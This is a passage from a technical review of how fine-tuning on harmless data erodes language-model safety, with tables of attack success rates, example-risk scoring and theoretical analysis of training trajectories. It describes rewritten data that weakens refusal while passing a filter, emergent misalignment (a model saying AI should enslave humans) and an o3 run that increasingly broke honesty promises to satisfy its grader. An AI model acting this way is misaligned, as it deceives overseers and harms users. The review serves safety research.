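The Llama runs used the officially recommended learning rate and batch size, so careless settings do not explain the losses. Malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were more vulnerable than the other categories in both models and on every dataset. A model's average over the eleven categories can therefore be acceptable even when its rate in one of them is not.

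Qi and colleagues suggested that the models might be forgetting their safety training, or that training for helpfulness might work against harmlessness, but they did not test either idea. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of safety as forgetting, and reports higher attack success rates for Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B after training on school mathematics, sentiment classification and code.

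### The same model and nearly the same data, with opposite results

Two 2026 papers report different results from fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, the model's attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. Wang, Hu and colleagues found no loss of safety in *Safety Offset Learning*, where the average harmfulness score was 1.01 before training and 1.00 after.

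The two groups used different lists of harmful requests, and Wang, Hu and colleagues used a cleaned version of Alpaca. They also trained with LoRA, whereas the 75.4% comes from full fine-tuning, and this difference is probably more important. With LoRA on 100 examples, the attack success rate in *When Safety Routing Breaks* fell slightly, to 2.4%. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, averaged over two random seeds. Two of the starting models had received extra safety training on about 10,000 refusals.

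| Starting model | Before | Full, 100 examples | Full, 5,000 | LoRA, 100 | LoRA, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| The same, with extra refusals | 0.0 | 59.6 | 67.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| The same, with extra refusals | 0.0 | 67.5 | 57.6 | 2.5 | 16.7 |

The full fine-tuning runs on 100 examples had only 25 steps. Full fine-tuning also lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000. Random guessing would give 25%. Few developers would keep such a model. The LoRA run on 5,000 examples is closer to what a developer might publish, because the model still scored 65.3% on MMLU, but it complied with 44.8% of harmful requests.

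Models with better safety scores before fine-tuning did not reliably have better scores afterward. With LoRA on 5,000 examples, the Qwen model with extra refusals went from 0% to 16.7% (lower is safer), while the ordinary one went from 7.3% to 9.1%. A version of Llama with only 256 extra safety examples went from 0% to 85.7% after full fine-tuning on 100 examples.

### Learning rate and number of steps

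LoRA sometimes damages safety more than full fine-tuning does. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the 1,000 training examples they had ranked as riskiest. Attack success was between 41% and 71% after LoRA, depending on the dataset and the ranking, and 10.7% after full fine-tuning. But their learning rate for full fine-tuning was 5 × 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the rate in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. Comparing the two methods means little unless the experimenter also varies the learning rate of each.

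The learning rate also mattered in other experiments. Qi and colleagues found more harm with a higher rate and smaller batches. In *Benign Samples Matter!*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that harm rose with the learning rate and then leveled off, and they suggest a lower rate as a simple precaution.

The effect of more steps is less regular. Springer and colleagues cite experiments in which refusal dropped sharply within five gradient steps. Wang, Zhang and colleagues saw a slower decline when they trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples with LoRA and a low learning rate. They measured safety with a reward model, a network that scores how safe an answer is. The score fell only from about 5 to 4 during most of the parameters' total movement, then dropped below 1 even though the parameters were moving more slowly. Someone who checked the model halfway through training would have seen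 a modest loss and might have expected a similar loss in the second half.

The final safety score was 3.8 after fine-tuning on 3,000 Alpaca examples and −0.3 after fine-tuning on 50,000. Each run made ten passes through its data, so the larger run also took about seventeen times as many training steps. The experiment does not separate the effect of more examples from the effect of more steps.

In Qi and colleagues' experiments, training for more epochs did not necessarily raise the harmfulness rate, perhaps because an overfitted model is worse at answering anything, including harmful requests. Full fine-tuning of Llama on 5,000 examples likewise gave a slightly lower attack success rate than full fine-tuning on 100. On this measure, a trajectory could leave K and later return simply because the model had become less capable.

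### Which examples do the damage

Wang, Zhang and colleagues tried to predict the risk of each training example. They fine-tuned a model on unsafe answers and used the resulting change in its weights as a danger direction, then obtained a safety direction from training on human preferences for safe answers. For each harmless example, they computed the update that a single gradient step would make and scaled it to unit length in each weight matrix. In each matrix, they subtracted the update's component along the safety direction from its component along the danger direction. The risk score is the sum of these differences.

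They then trained a separate copy of each model on each of five sets of 1,000 Dolly examples, ranging from the highest risk scores to the lowest. These are the attack success rates, in per cent.

| Model | Highest risk | High | Middle | Low | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.3 | 29.5 | 10.2 | 7.3 | 2.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 79.8 | 57.3 | 37.5 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 45.3 | 14.7 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 0.4 |

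Fine-tuning with the same method, number of steps and data source can therefore leave a model almost entirely safe or mostly unsafe. In ten of the twelve combinations of model, dataset and danger direction, attack success fell steadily from the highest-risk set to the lowest.

The risk score deserves more caution than these differences. It has to be computed at a particular checkpoint, and in a few of the twelve cases Wang, Zhang and colleagues rejected their first choice because its scores did not predict the damage consistently, so they were tuning the score on the result it was meant to predict. A simpler method, which uses a reward model to rate how unsafe each example looks, gave an average difference of 44 percentage points between the highest-risk and lowest-risk sets, compared with 50 for theirs, though it ordered the sets in between less well.

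They attribute this to harmless data gradually pushing the parameters in the danger direction. The projections do grow throughout training in all six combinations of model and dataset, but some movement in that direction may be common to any training on written answers. Wang, Hu and colleagues compared the updates that harmless and harmful data made to one type of weight matrix, and found a cosine of 0.29 between ordinary Alpaca examples and one harmful dataset. The Alpaca examples caused no measurable harm in their experiments, so an update can point partly in a harmful direction without making the model less safe.

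Bach and colleagues (2026) used a simpler quantity, the size of an example's gradient at the aligned model. They trained on 3,000 Dolly examples chosen in different ways and measured attack success on AdvBench.

| Model | Before | Medium gradients | Random choice | Largest gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.1% | 5.8% | 12.7% | 18.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 4.9% | 9.8% | 15.1% |

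The advantage of medium gradients persisted over a sequence of four datasets: Dolly, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. Averaged over the four stages, Qwen-2.5-7B had an attack success rate of 36.7% after training on all the data, 31.1% after training on a random fifth and 10.2% after training on the fifth whose gradients were nearest the median. For Llama the figures were 44.2%, 31.9% and 18.3%. The random fifth is the fairer comparison, since training on less data might itself reduce the damage. Standard deviations for these methods were as high as 23 points, which Bach and colleagues attribute to differences between the four stages. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients reduced the attack success rate further, to 8.4% for Qwen and 13.3% for Llama, but lowered task performance by 0.8 and 1.9 points.

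Examples with large gradients tended to have very short answers where the aligned model would have written more. Bach and colleagues propose that such examples pull the model back towards its state before alignment. The evidence for this is modest. Qwen's KL divergence from the pretrained model was lower after training on large-gradient examples (0.14) than on medium-gradient ones (0.18), but training on random examples brought it almost as close (0.15) and did much less damage than training on large-gradient ones.

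Gradient size also failed as a general predictor when Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested a score based on it, adjusted for answer length. On Alpaca with Qwen3-8B, the examples the score ranked riskiest led to an attack success rate of 2.9%, compared with 25.8% for those it ranked safest. The text of the examples has no obvious sign of risk either. According to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), earlier work had singled out lists, bullet points and mathematical formats rather than short answers.

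*When Safety Routing Breaks* tests aggressive training on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients looked least dangerous under each of two published ranking methods. Full fine-tuning on these examples gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attack success rates of 52.7% and 66.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples. With the extra-refusals version, one of the methods did worse than random choice. Careful selection can keep a model safe when updates are small, but it seems to help much less when they are large.

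The paper's explanation is that refusal depends on a few sensitive directions in the last layers, and that fine-tuning makes the model more sensitive along them. After 100 examples, the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix for refusals had grown 11.2-fold in one matrix of the final layer, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. Copying the aligned model's final-layer activations into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of its refusal margin. This result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the final activations almost completely determine the next token, so copying them would restore most of the margin wherever in the network the damage had occurred.

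### Harmless requests that the model would refuse

In *Safety Offset Learning*, fine-tuning on ordinary Alpaca data did little harm, even with 1,000 examples and 300 steps. Wang, Hu and colleagues then rewrote the requests to be harmless but more likely to be refused by the model, and kept Alpaca's original answers. The harmfulness scores on AdvBench changed as follows:

| Model | After ordinary Alpaca | After rewritten requests |
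|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 1.04 | 2.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.13 | 2.82 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 1.00 | 2.08 |

The proposed explanation is that the model learns to answer requests it would have refused, and that this behavior spreads to harmful requests. The best evidence comes from four datasets with the same 100 answers but different versions of the requests. The aligned Llama-3.1-8B refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the requests, and the harmfulness scores after training were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, respectively. Since the answers were identical, their content cannot account for the increase. Each dataset had only one training run, so the general trend is more reliable than the small step from 1.62 to 1.72.

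A high initial refusal rate on the fine-tuning requests is not enough by itself to make training erode a model's safety. In one comparison, the model at first refused 91% of the requests in one dataset and 94% in another, but after training, attacks on it succeeded 69% and 5% of the time, respectively. Wang, Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to a superficial pattern in the second set of requests, which let the model learn a narrow exception instead of becoming less inclined to refuse in general. They cannot yet tell before training whether an arbitrary dataset contains such a pattern.

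Llama Guard, a filter for harmful content, flagged none of the rewritten data and 0.6% of ordinary Alpaca. Using the rewritten data to weaken a model would be an attack rather than benign fine-tuning, but a provider that accepts everything its filter passes has to count such datasets among the disturbances when it computes a guaranteed kernel.

The results also depend on the measure. When all 1,000 examples were rewritten, attack success on one model reached 94%, but the average harmfulness score was only 2.47 out of 5. Attack success here is the share of answers without a refusal phrase, and many of those answers gave little harmful help. Openly harmful training data raised the scores much further in every comparison.

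### Model families and larger models

Every model family tested has lost some safety, but by different amounts. With LoRA on 5,000 Alpaca examples, Llama-3.1 ended at 44.8% and Qwen2.5 at 9.1%. In the four-dataset sequence of Bach and colleagues, the two were much closer, at 44.2% and 36.7%, while the smaller Qwen3-4B averaged 16.6%. These differences could come from the architecture or from each developer's safety training, and the experiments do not isolate either cause.

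Most of the models have between three and eight billion parameters. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B on examples that they had ranked by risk using the 8B model. The highest-risk examples led to attack success rates of 55.1% for the 14B model and 28.9% for the 32B model, compared with 7.1% and 2.0% for the lowest-risk examples. The 32B model may be more robust, or a ranking made for a smaller model may miss the examples that would harm it most. In 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo, a larger commercial model, lost more safety than Llama-2-7b-Chat on both of the datasets used to fine-tune the two models. There is little published evidence of this kind about the strongest models of 2026.

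### Truthfulness and image generation

Bach and colleagues also measured TruthfulQA scores over their four-dataset sequence. Qwen-2.5-7B averaged 38.2 when trained on all the data and 50.2 when trained on the examples with the smallest gradients. Scores on four tests of reasoning and reading usually differed by only a point or two between methods, so a developer who watched only those tests would have missed the difference in TruthfulQA scores.

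*SPQR* (2025) describes a similar problem in image generators. After fine-tuning on harmless data, harmful images reappeared while picture quality and faithfulness to the prompt often held steady or improved.

### Emergent misalignment

In the experiments so far, fine-tuning eroded a behaviour that developers had trained into the model. Fine-tuning can also produce new misbehaviour unrelated to the training task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to behave badly in conversations that did not involve code. For instance, it said that AI should enslave humans. They call this emergent misalignment. According to Nature Asia, the fine-tuned version of GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions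 about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original.

This result shows how much the context of an answer matters, but it does not show that benign fine-tuning takes models out of K, because code with hidden security flaws is not harmless data. In an earlier paper, *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues gave the request for insecure code an innocent reason, such as teaching security, and the broad misalignment did not appear. As with the rewritten Alpaca requests, a filter that checked only the answers would miss what made the dataset dangerous.

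Data with no visible sign of misalignment can misalign a model trained on it. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a GPT-4.1 model, misaligned by training on insecure code, generated lists of numbers. The experimenters removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining numbers, which a person would probably call harmless, could still misalign it.

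When refusal erodes, the model leaves K by crossing a boundary that the developer already knows how to measure. A model with emergent misalignment, however, might still refuse every request on the test list, and so stay inside a K that covers only refusal. The remedy is to define K more broadly, using open-ended questions on subjects far from the training data, but nobody can list every form the misbehaviour might take.

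Testing a vision-language model only on text can underestimate how much fine-tuning has damaged its safety. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, trained Gemma3-4B on a narrow set of harmful answers about pictures of faces. On a misalignment scale from 0 to 100, the model then scored 41 on unrelated questions in text alone and 71 on those with images.

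### Reward-seeking during reinforcement learning

Training that makes a model more capable can change its motives as well as its refusals. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They wanted to know whether the model had come to aim at whatever would be rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. This is hard to observe because a model that follows its grader and one that follows its developers behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

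The experiment used two copies of each checkpoint, each trained on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. Both copies then received a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
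|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during the run, though the strength of the trend varied. When the documents set users against developers and left out the grader, the model's choices changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that the rise occurred simply because later checkpoints had absorbed the documents better.

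The run shows that a safety-relevant property can worsen over long training on tasks meant only to improve capability. It does not show fine-tuning undoing alignment, because the starting model had no safety training. If membership in K required the difference in the table to be at most 50 points, the early checkpoint would be in K and the late one would not. Monitoring this difference would take a lot of compute, because measuring it at a single point in parameter space requires two further fine-tuning runs.

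### What one run can refute

A set K of models is invariant only if every permitted training run that starts in K stays in K, so a single run that leaves K is a counterexample. Let K be the models with a harmfulness rate of at most 10% on the 330 requests of Qi and colleagues, where the rate is the share of requests that get the worst kind of answer. Llama-2-7b-Chat gave such an answer to one request before training on Alpaca and to 53 (16%) afterwards, so K is not invariant under a permitted set of training runs that includes this one. If the 330 requests were a random sample from a larger population, the rate in that population after training would be roughly 12% to 20% with 95% confidence, still above the threshold.

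Such a run also shows that its starting model is outside the invariance kernel, and gives an upper limit on that run's exit time. Attack success on Llama with its extra refusals rose from 0% to 59.6% in 25 steps, so with the same 10% threshold the model left K by step 25. Other models in K might still be in the invariance kernel, since nobody has tested more than a few starting points.

A counterexample refutes invariance only for the kind of training that produced it. For example, a full fine-tuning run at a high learning rate does not refute invariance under LoRA, but the LoRA runs on 5,000 examples do, because they took the same Llama model from 0% to 31.2%. A narrower rule that allowed only low learning rates and low-risk examples might keep every trajectory inside K. The experiments in which safety survived are consistent with this but do not prove it, because each follows only one trajectory.

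Viability requires only one safe trajectory, so no number of unsafe runs can refute it. The trainer could have stopped or, if the model had to learn something, chosen other data or a lower learning rate. A successful run shows that its starting model can reach a safe and competent one. Bach and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on medium-gradient examples and ended with an attack success rate of 4.9%. If K allows rates up to 10% and the finished model performs the task well enough, the starting model is in the ordinary capture basin of the models that are both safe and competent. Showing that it is in the viable-capture basin would also require safety tests at every training step. Proving that a model cannot learn a task safely would require a bound on all permitted trajectories, including those nobody has run.

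## Why training trajectories leave the safe set

Fine-tuning on harmless data can take a model out of K, but simple geometry suggests this should almost never happen. Suppose safety depends on only d directions in a parameter space of n dimensions. On average, a random update has a fraction d/n of its squared length in those directions. For d = 10 and n = 8 billion, that is one part in 800 million.

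In February 2026, Springer and colleagues used this to estimate how much fine-tuning damages safety. Their safety loss is the KL divergence between the aligned model and the fine-tuned one on safety prompts. For a small parameter change Δθ, it is about ½ΔθᵀFΔθ. For a random update of length r, the expected loss is r² tr(F)/(2n). If F has only d non-zero eigenvalues, this expected loss is at most d/n times the loss from a step of the same length in the most sensitive direction.

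Springer and colleagues present this estimate but reject it because gradients are not random. They cite an experiment in which changing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety, while changing a random 3% had almost no effect. The experiment shows that sensitive directions exist, but it does not explain why training on arithmetic problems would move a model along them.

The first gradient may already have a sizeable component in the sensitive directions. The distance moved along them then grows in proportion to t, and the safety loss in proportion to t². Springer and colleagues treat this as the easy case. Their theory is about gradients that start almost orthogonal to the sensitive directions and turn towards them during training.

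### The Alignment Instability Condition

Let M be the space spanned by the d eigenvectors of F(θ*) with the largest eigenvalues, and let P be the projection onto M. Let H be the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss, the matrix of its second derivatives. The Alignment Instability Condition has three parts, all evaluated at the aligned model θ*:

- Low-rank sensitivity: the d-th eigenvalue of F is at least λ, and all the smaller ones add up to at most ε.
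- Initial orthogonality: ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε, so the first step almost misses M.
- Curvature coupling: ‖F^½PHg‖ ≥ γ.

The vector Hg is the acceleration of gradient flow. Since the velocity is −g, differentiating it once more gives Hg, and the path begins as

θ(t) − θ* = −tg + ½t²Hg + O(t³).

Initial orthogonality makes the first term nearly vanish inside M. Curvature coupling means that the second term does not.

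Springer and colleagues then prove two theorems. The first bounds the damage from moving into M:

safety loss ≥ ½‖F^½P(θ − θ*)‖² − O(‖θ − θ*‖³).

The second bounds how far gradient flow moves into M, up to a constant in the ε term:

‖F^½P(θ(t) − θ*)‖ ≥ ½γt² − εt − O(t³).

If ε = 0 and the error terms are ignored, substituting the second expression into the first gives a safety loss of γ²t⁴/8. Under this quartic law, doubling the training time multiplies the loss by sixteen.

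### A model with two parameters

A small example shows how a trajectory can turn towards danger. Let w be a parameter that the task needs and s one that affects safety. The two losses are

task loss = ½(w − 1)² + cws and safety loss = ½λs²,

with c = 0.1 and λ = 100. Training starts at (0, 0), where the safety loss is zero, and follows gradient flow on the task loss alone:

w′ = 1 − w − cs and s′ = −cw.

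At the start, s′ is zero and the model moves only along w. As w grows, lowering s reduces the coupling term cws, so s starts to fall. Early on, w ≈ t, so s ≈ −ct²/2 and the safety loss is about λc²t⁴/8, which is t⁴/8 for these values.

| Time t | s | Safety loss | Quartic approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.0019 | 0.00018 | 0.00020 |
| 0.4 | −0.0070 | 0.0025 | 0.0032 |
| 1 | −0.037 | 0.068 | 0.125 |
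| 2 | −0.114 | 0.65 | 2.0 |

From t = 0.2 to t = 0.4, the loss grows 14-fold, close to the predicted 16-fold. By t = 1, the approximation is nearly twice the true value.

Let K be the set where the safety loss is at most 0.01, which is the strip |s| ≤ 0.0141. The model leaves K at about t = 0.58. On the lower edge of the strip, the velocity points outwards wherever w is positive, so Nagumo's condition fails there. The point (1, 0) has zero safety loss and zero task loss, and the straight path to it along the w-axis stays in K. The starting model is therefore in the viable-capture basin of the models that solve the task, but gradient flow does not follow that path.

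Even a small overlap between the first gradient and s can hide the quartic law. If the gradient had 1% of its length along s, this would contribute −0.01t to s, compared with −0.05t² from the curvature, and the overlap term would be larger until t = 0.2.

### Gaps in the quartic law

Springer and colleagues state the law as a loss of order λγ²t⁴, but the λ should not be there because the definition of γ already includes F^½. In the example, γ = √λ·c = 1, and the loss is γ²t⁴/8, without another factor of λ = 100. The extra λ does no harm for a single model, because order notation ignores constant factors, but it gives the wrong dependence on sensitivity. Doubling λ in the example doubles the safety loss, whereas λγ²t⁴ would quadruple. The proof in the paper's appendix ends with γ²t⁴.

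A more serious problem is the error term in the first theorem. The distance from θ* grows like t, so the error is of order t³, and for small t this is larger than the t⁴ that the law is meant to establish. The law can in fact fail. Change the safety loss in the example to

½λ(s + cw²/2)²

and leave everything else alone. The Fisher matrix at the start is the same, and so are the gradient and the coupling, so the Alignment Instability Condition holds with the same constants. But the safest value of s now falls as w rises, and the trajectory follows it. At t = 0.2 the safety loss is 0.0000027 instead of 0.00018, and it grows like t⁶.

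What matters is how the path bends relative to K. For a safety margin h, gradient flow gives

h″ = gᵀ(∇²h)g + ∇h·Hg.

The first term describes how the margin's level sets bend, and the second describes how the path bends. The Alignment Instability Condition includes only the bending of the path. An appendix allows the sensitive directions to rotate if the coupling is stronger than the rotation, but this modified example doesn't meet that condition. The main text, however, describes the effects of rotation as constant-factor and lower-order corrections.

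The theory also assumes that the model starts perfectly aligned, so any movement in a sensitive direction makes it less safe. Real models don't start perfectly aligned. The two that Springer and colleagues test score 1.24 and 1.11 for harmfulness before fine-tuning, on a scale where the best score is 1. If the ideal value of s in the original example were −0.01 rather than 0, the same training run would make the model safer until about t = 0.48 and less safe after that.

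Finally, the theorems hold until some time t₀ that the paper does not estimate. A model's safety loss can rise while the model stays in K, so proving that it leaves would require showing that the lower bound reaches the edge of K before t₀.

### What Springer and colleagues measured

The experiments support low-rank sensitivity. Springer and colleagues computed gradients for 100 safe answers, compressed them with a random projection and found that the eigenvalues of the resulting Fisher matrix fell steeply in every layer. Only the steep decline within the first 100 eigenvalues counts as evidence, because a matrix built from 100 gradients has rank at most 100 for any model.

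Two small models were also fine-tuned on seven datasets, including SamSum, a collection of dialogues with summaries. Gemini 2.5 Flash then scored the models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, full | LLaMA-3.2-3B, LoRA | LLaMA-3.2-3B, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| SamSum | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
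| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 random GSM8K problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 100 Alpaca examples chosen to break safety | 3.15 | 3.68 | 1.18 | 3.70 |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

Springer and colleagues conclude that all fine-tuning increases harmfulness and that degradation is unavoidable. Their table contradicts this. LLaMA with LoRA scored 1.11 before fine-tuning and 1.10 after training on either SamSum or GSM8K. The 0.01 drop is too small to count as an improvement, but neither run measurably increased harmfulness. The theory is consistent with these runs if the Alignment Instability Condition does not hold for them, but then degradation is inevitable only for some combinations of model, data and training method.

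GSM8K was the most damaging of the three harmless datasets for Qwen and the least damaging for LLaMA under full fine-tuning. This fits the idea that γ depends on both the model and the data. But the Qwen runs used twice the learning rate, so the models' scores are not directly comparable.

To predict the damage, Springer and colleagues calculated an overlap score, ΔθᵀFΔθ, in the compressed space. With full fine-tuning, the score was higher on the dangerous datasets than on the harmless ones, except for the selected Alpaca examples. With LoRA, there was no clear relationship. Because the score uses the finished update, it would be equally high whether the model moved into M from the first step or curved into it later. The score therefore tests whether sensitive directions matter, but not curvature coupling or the quartic law.

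Springer and colleagues say that estimating the curvature would cost too much. Computing the whole Hessian would, but the condition needs only the single vector Hg, which is approximately

[g(θ* + δg) − g(θ*)]/δ

for a small δ. This takes two gradient evaluations. Taking its inner product with the gradients of a hundred refusals would then give an estimate of γ. Numerical precision might be a problem, but the cost would be far below that of a fine-tuning run.

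### Is the aligned model in a sharp region?

Springer and colleagues describe alignment as a sharp, low-dimensional structure. Measurements in *When Safety Routing Breaks* are consistent with it being low-dimensional. Before the extra safety training, the largest eigenvalues of the Fisher matrices for refusals accounted for 49% of the sum of the top 64, compared with 27% for science questions. By one criterion, the refusal matrices had an effective rank of 8 and the science matrices 11.

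The safety training made the refusal matrices much flatter, lowering their largest eigenvalues about a hundredfold in most layers. Benign fine-tuning later sharpened the final layers again. On this account, a model can start in a flat region and become fragile during training, so an estimate of F at the starting point would understate the danger.

Part of the flattening may be an effect of the method. The paper computes gradients of the log-probability of a refusal, and these shrink as the model becomes more confident. If a model either refuses, with probability p, or complies, the squared gradient with respect to the log-odds is (1 − p)². Raising p from 90% to 99% reduces this a hundredfold, even if the log-odds depend on the weights in the same way as before. Confidence does not explain all of the flattening, since the middle layers continued to flatten during benign fine-tuning while refusal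 was failing.

The same paper indirectly supports the claim that initial orthogonality does not protect safety. Full fine-tuning on the examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety still broke refusal. However, the updates were so large that a small initial overlap could also have caused this.

### Reversion towards an earlier model

Under gradient flow, the safety margin changes at the rate −∇h·g, so a trajectory stays in K as long as this rate is not negative at the boundary. One explanation is that curvature makes the rate negative. Other explanations attribute the change to the model's history or present outputs.

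*A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning tends to undo recent training. Because pretraining is long and alignment is short, the aligned model stays close to the state that early training produced. Later updates then have a component that points back towards that state, whatever their data. If that state lies outside K, the proposal implies that the velocity near the boundary has an outward component, whose direction one can find before fine-tuning.

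The experiments measure this direction in the model's internal activations rather than its weights. The cosine between the change in activations and the reversion direction was 0.43 after the first update and 0.65 by step 20. The square of the cosine is the share of the squared movement along that direction, and it rose from 18% to 42%. In all 24 combinations of run and step, the cosine was above the 99th percentile for random directions. This is a weak test because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. In 4,096 dimensions, for example, the 99th percentile is only about 0.04. A better comparison would be the reversion direction of an unrelated model, or a direction common to all fine-tuning.

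An intervention gives stronger evidence. Blocking movement along the reversion direction reduced harmfulness after 100 steps from 19.0% to 8.5% with little loss in task performance, so the direction clearly matters in this setting. But blocking changed the final cosine from 0.65 to −0.21, not to zero. The blocked model therefore ended up displaced away from its earlier state, which may account for some of the benefit. The paper does not claim that this is the only direction relevant to safety.

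If safety is sensitive to the reversion direction, a cosine of 0.43 after one update is also hard to reconcile with initial orthogonality. It suggests first-order motion from the beginning, which curvature may then amplify.

### Elasticity towards pretraining

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the term elasticity for an aligned model's tendency to return to its pretrained behaviour under further fine-tuning. Its theory treats a language model as a program that compresses data. Training on a dataset shortens the code needed to represent that data, and a model of limited size has to divide its capacity among datasets.

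Ji and colleagues give a theorem about a model trained on pretraining data D₁, then on much smaller alignment data D₂, then on a still smaller set D₃. It describes how well the model compresses D₁ and D₂ as D₃ grows. If D₁ is k times as large as D₂, the compression rate for D₂ changes about k times as fast as the rate for D₁. With 10,000 times more pretraining data than alignment data, it would change about 10,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs in series, where the weaker one stretches more.

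The theorem assumes a model trained on all three datasets pooled together, so it does not describe the training trajectory of fine-tuning, which starts from existing weights and uses only D₃. It also assumes a particular heavy-tailed distribution of probabilities within the data. The sign of the result also conflicts with its interpretation. Ji and colleagues define the normalised rate as a constant minus the code length, so a higher rate means better compression. In the theorem, both rates rise as D₃ grows, which by this definition means the model is getting better on both datasets, but they interpret it as the model getting worse.

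Their experiments are more informative. In one, they saved three successive checkpoints during supervised fine-tuning and collected answers from each. They then trained later checkpoints on earlier checkpoints' answers (backwards) and earlier checkpoints on later checkpoints' answers (forwards). Training backwards gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes by less than 0.001. For Llama2-7B on Alpaca, the loss was 0.159 going from the second checkpoint to the first and 0.202 going from the first to the second. This fits a pull towards the original model, but the loss might also be lower just because earlier checkpoints produce more predictable answers.

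In another experiment, models were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer but lost their safety faster, and the decline slowed after the initial drop. The drop was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining data. Because the unsafe examples directly opposed the safe ones, these results do not show that harmless data causes the same loss of safety.

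In a reversed version of the experiment, models trained first on negative film reviews and then on positive ones rebounded too, which also fits badly with a pull towards unsafe behaviour in particular. Elasticity would take a model out of K only if its pretrained behaviour lies outside K. Bach and colleagues extend elasticity to individual examples, arguing that those with large gradients most strongly trigger the return to pretrained behaviour.

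### A rebound that depends on the present model

Pretraining may not be needed to explain why heavily aligned models decline faster. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) derives the first-order change in the probability of an aligned answer during one step of supervised fine-tuning. This change is the sum of a driving force, which comes from the training data, and a rebound force, which comes from the model's current answers.

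Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the training answers and lowers that of the answers the model would otherwise have given. If the model gives almost the same refusal every time, most of this reduction falls on one answer. In the simplest version, in which examples interact only through shared tokens, the rebound force is

−p Σaᵢ² + (1 − p) Σbᵢ²,

where p is the probability of an aligned answer, aᵢ are the token probabilities given that the answer is aligned, and bᵢ are those given that it is not. Suppose p = 0.95 and non-aligned answers are spread evenly over ten opening words. If every refusal begins with the same word, the force is −0.945. If refusals are spread evenly over five opening words, it is −0.185. A narrow set of refusals is therefore about five times as exposed.

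This force is multiplied by p(1 − p), which shrinks as the model becomes more reliable. For the model with a single opening word, raising p from 0.95 to 0.99 slightly strengthens the force but reduces its first-order effect on p by nearly four fifths. The formula therefore does not imply that a more aligned model always declines faster at first.

In Huang and colleagues' account, the outward velocity near the boundary of K depends on how varied the model's current answers are and how closely the training data resembles aligned or non-aligned answers. Their experiments with safety, emergent misalignment and sentiment agree with the predicted reversals, and controlled experiments on safety are consistent with a stronger rebound when the data is less varied. The derivation assumes that the way examples influence one another stays roughly constant during fine-tuning, whereas Springer and colleagues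 rely on changes in the gradient along the path.

### Spillover from fitting the data

A model may also be unable to learn its new examples without changing its answers elsewhere. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove a version of this in *Local Edits, Global Spillover* for squared-error training on a few examples. As long as the parameters don't move far, training moves them almost entirely within the tangent space spanned by the gradients of the model's outputs on those examples. If every direction in this space also affects the outputs on some other set of inputs, those outputs must change.

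Let r₀ be the initial error on the training examples and σ the largest singular value of their matrix of gradients. To remove the error, the parameters must move at least about ‖r₀‖/σ. Let γₒᵥ be the smallest change in the other outputs, in root-mean-square terms, per unit of movement in the tangent space. The average squared change in those outputs is then at least a constant times

(γₒᵥ‖r₀‖/σ)².

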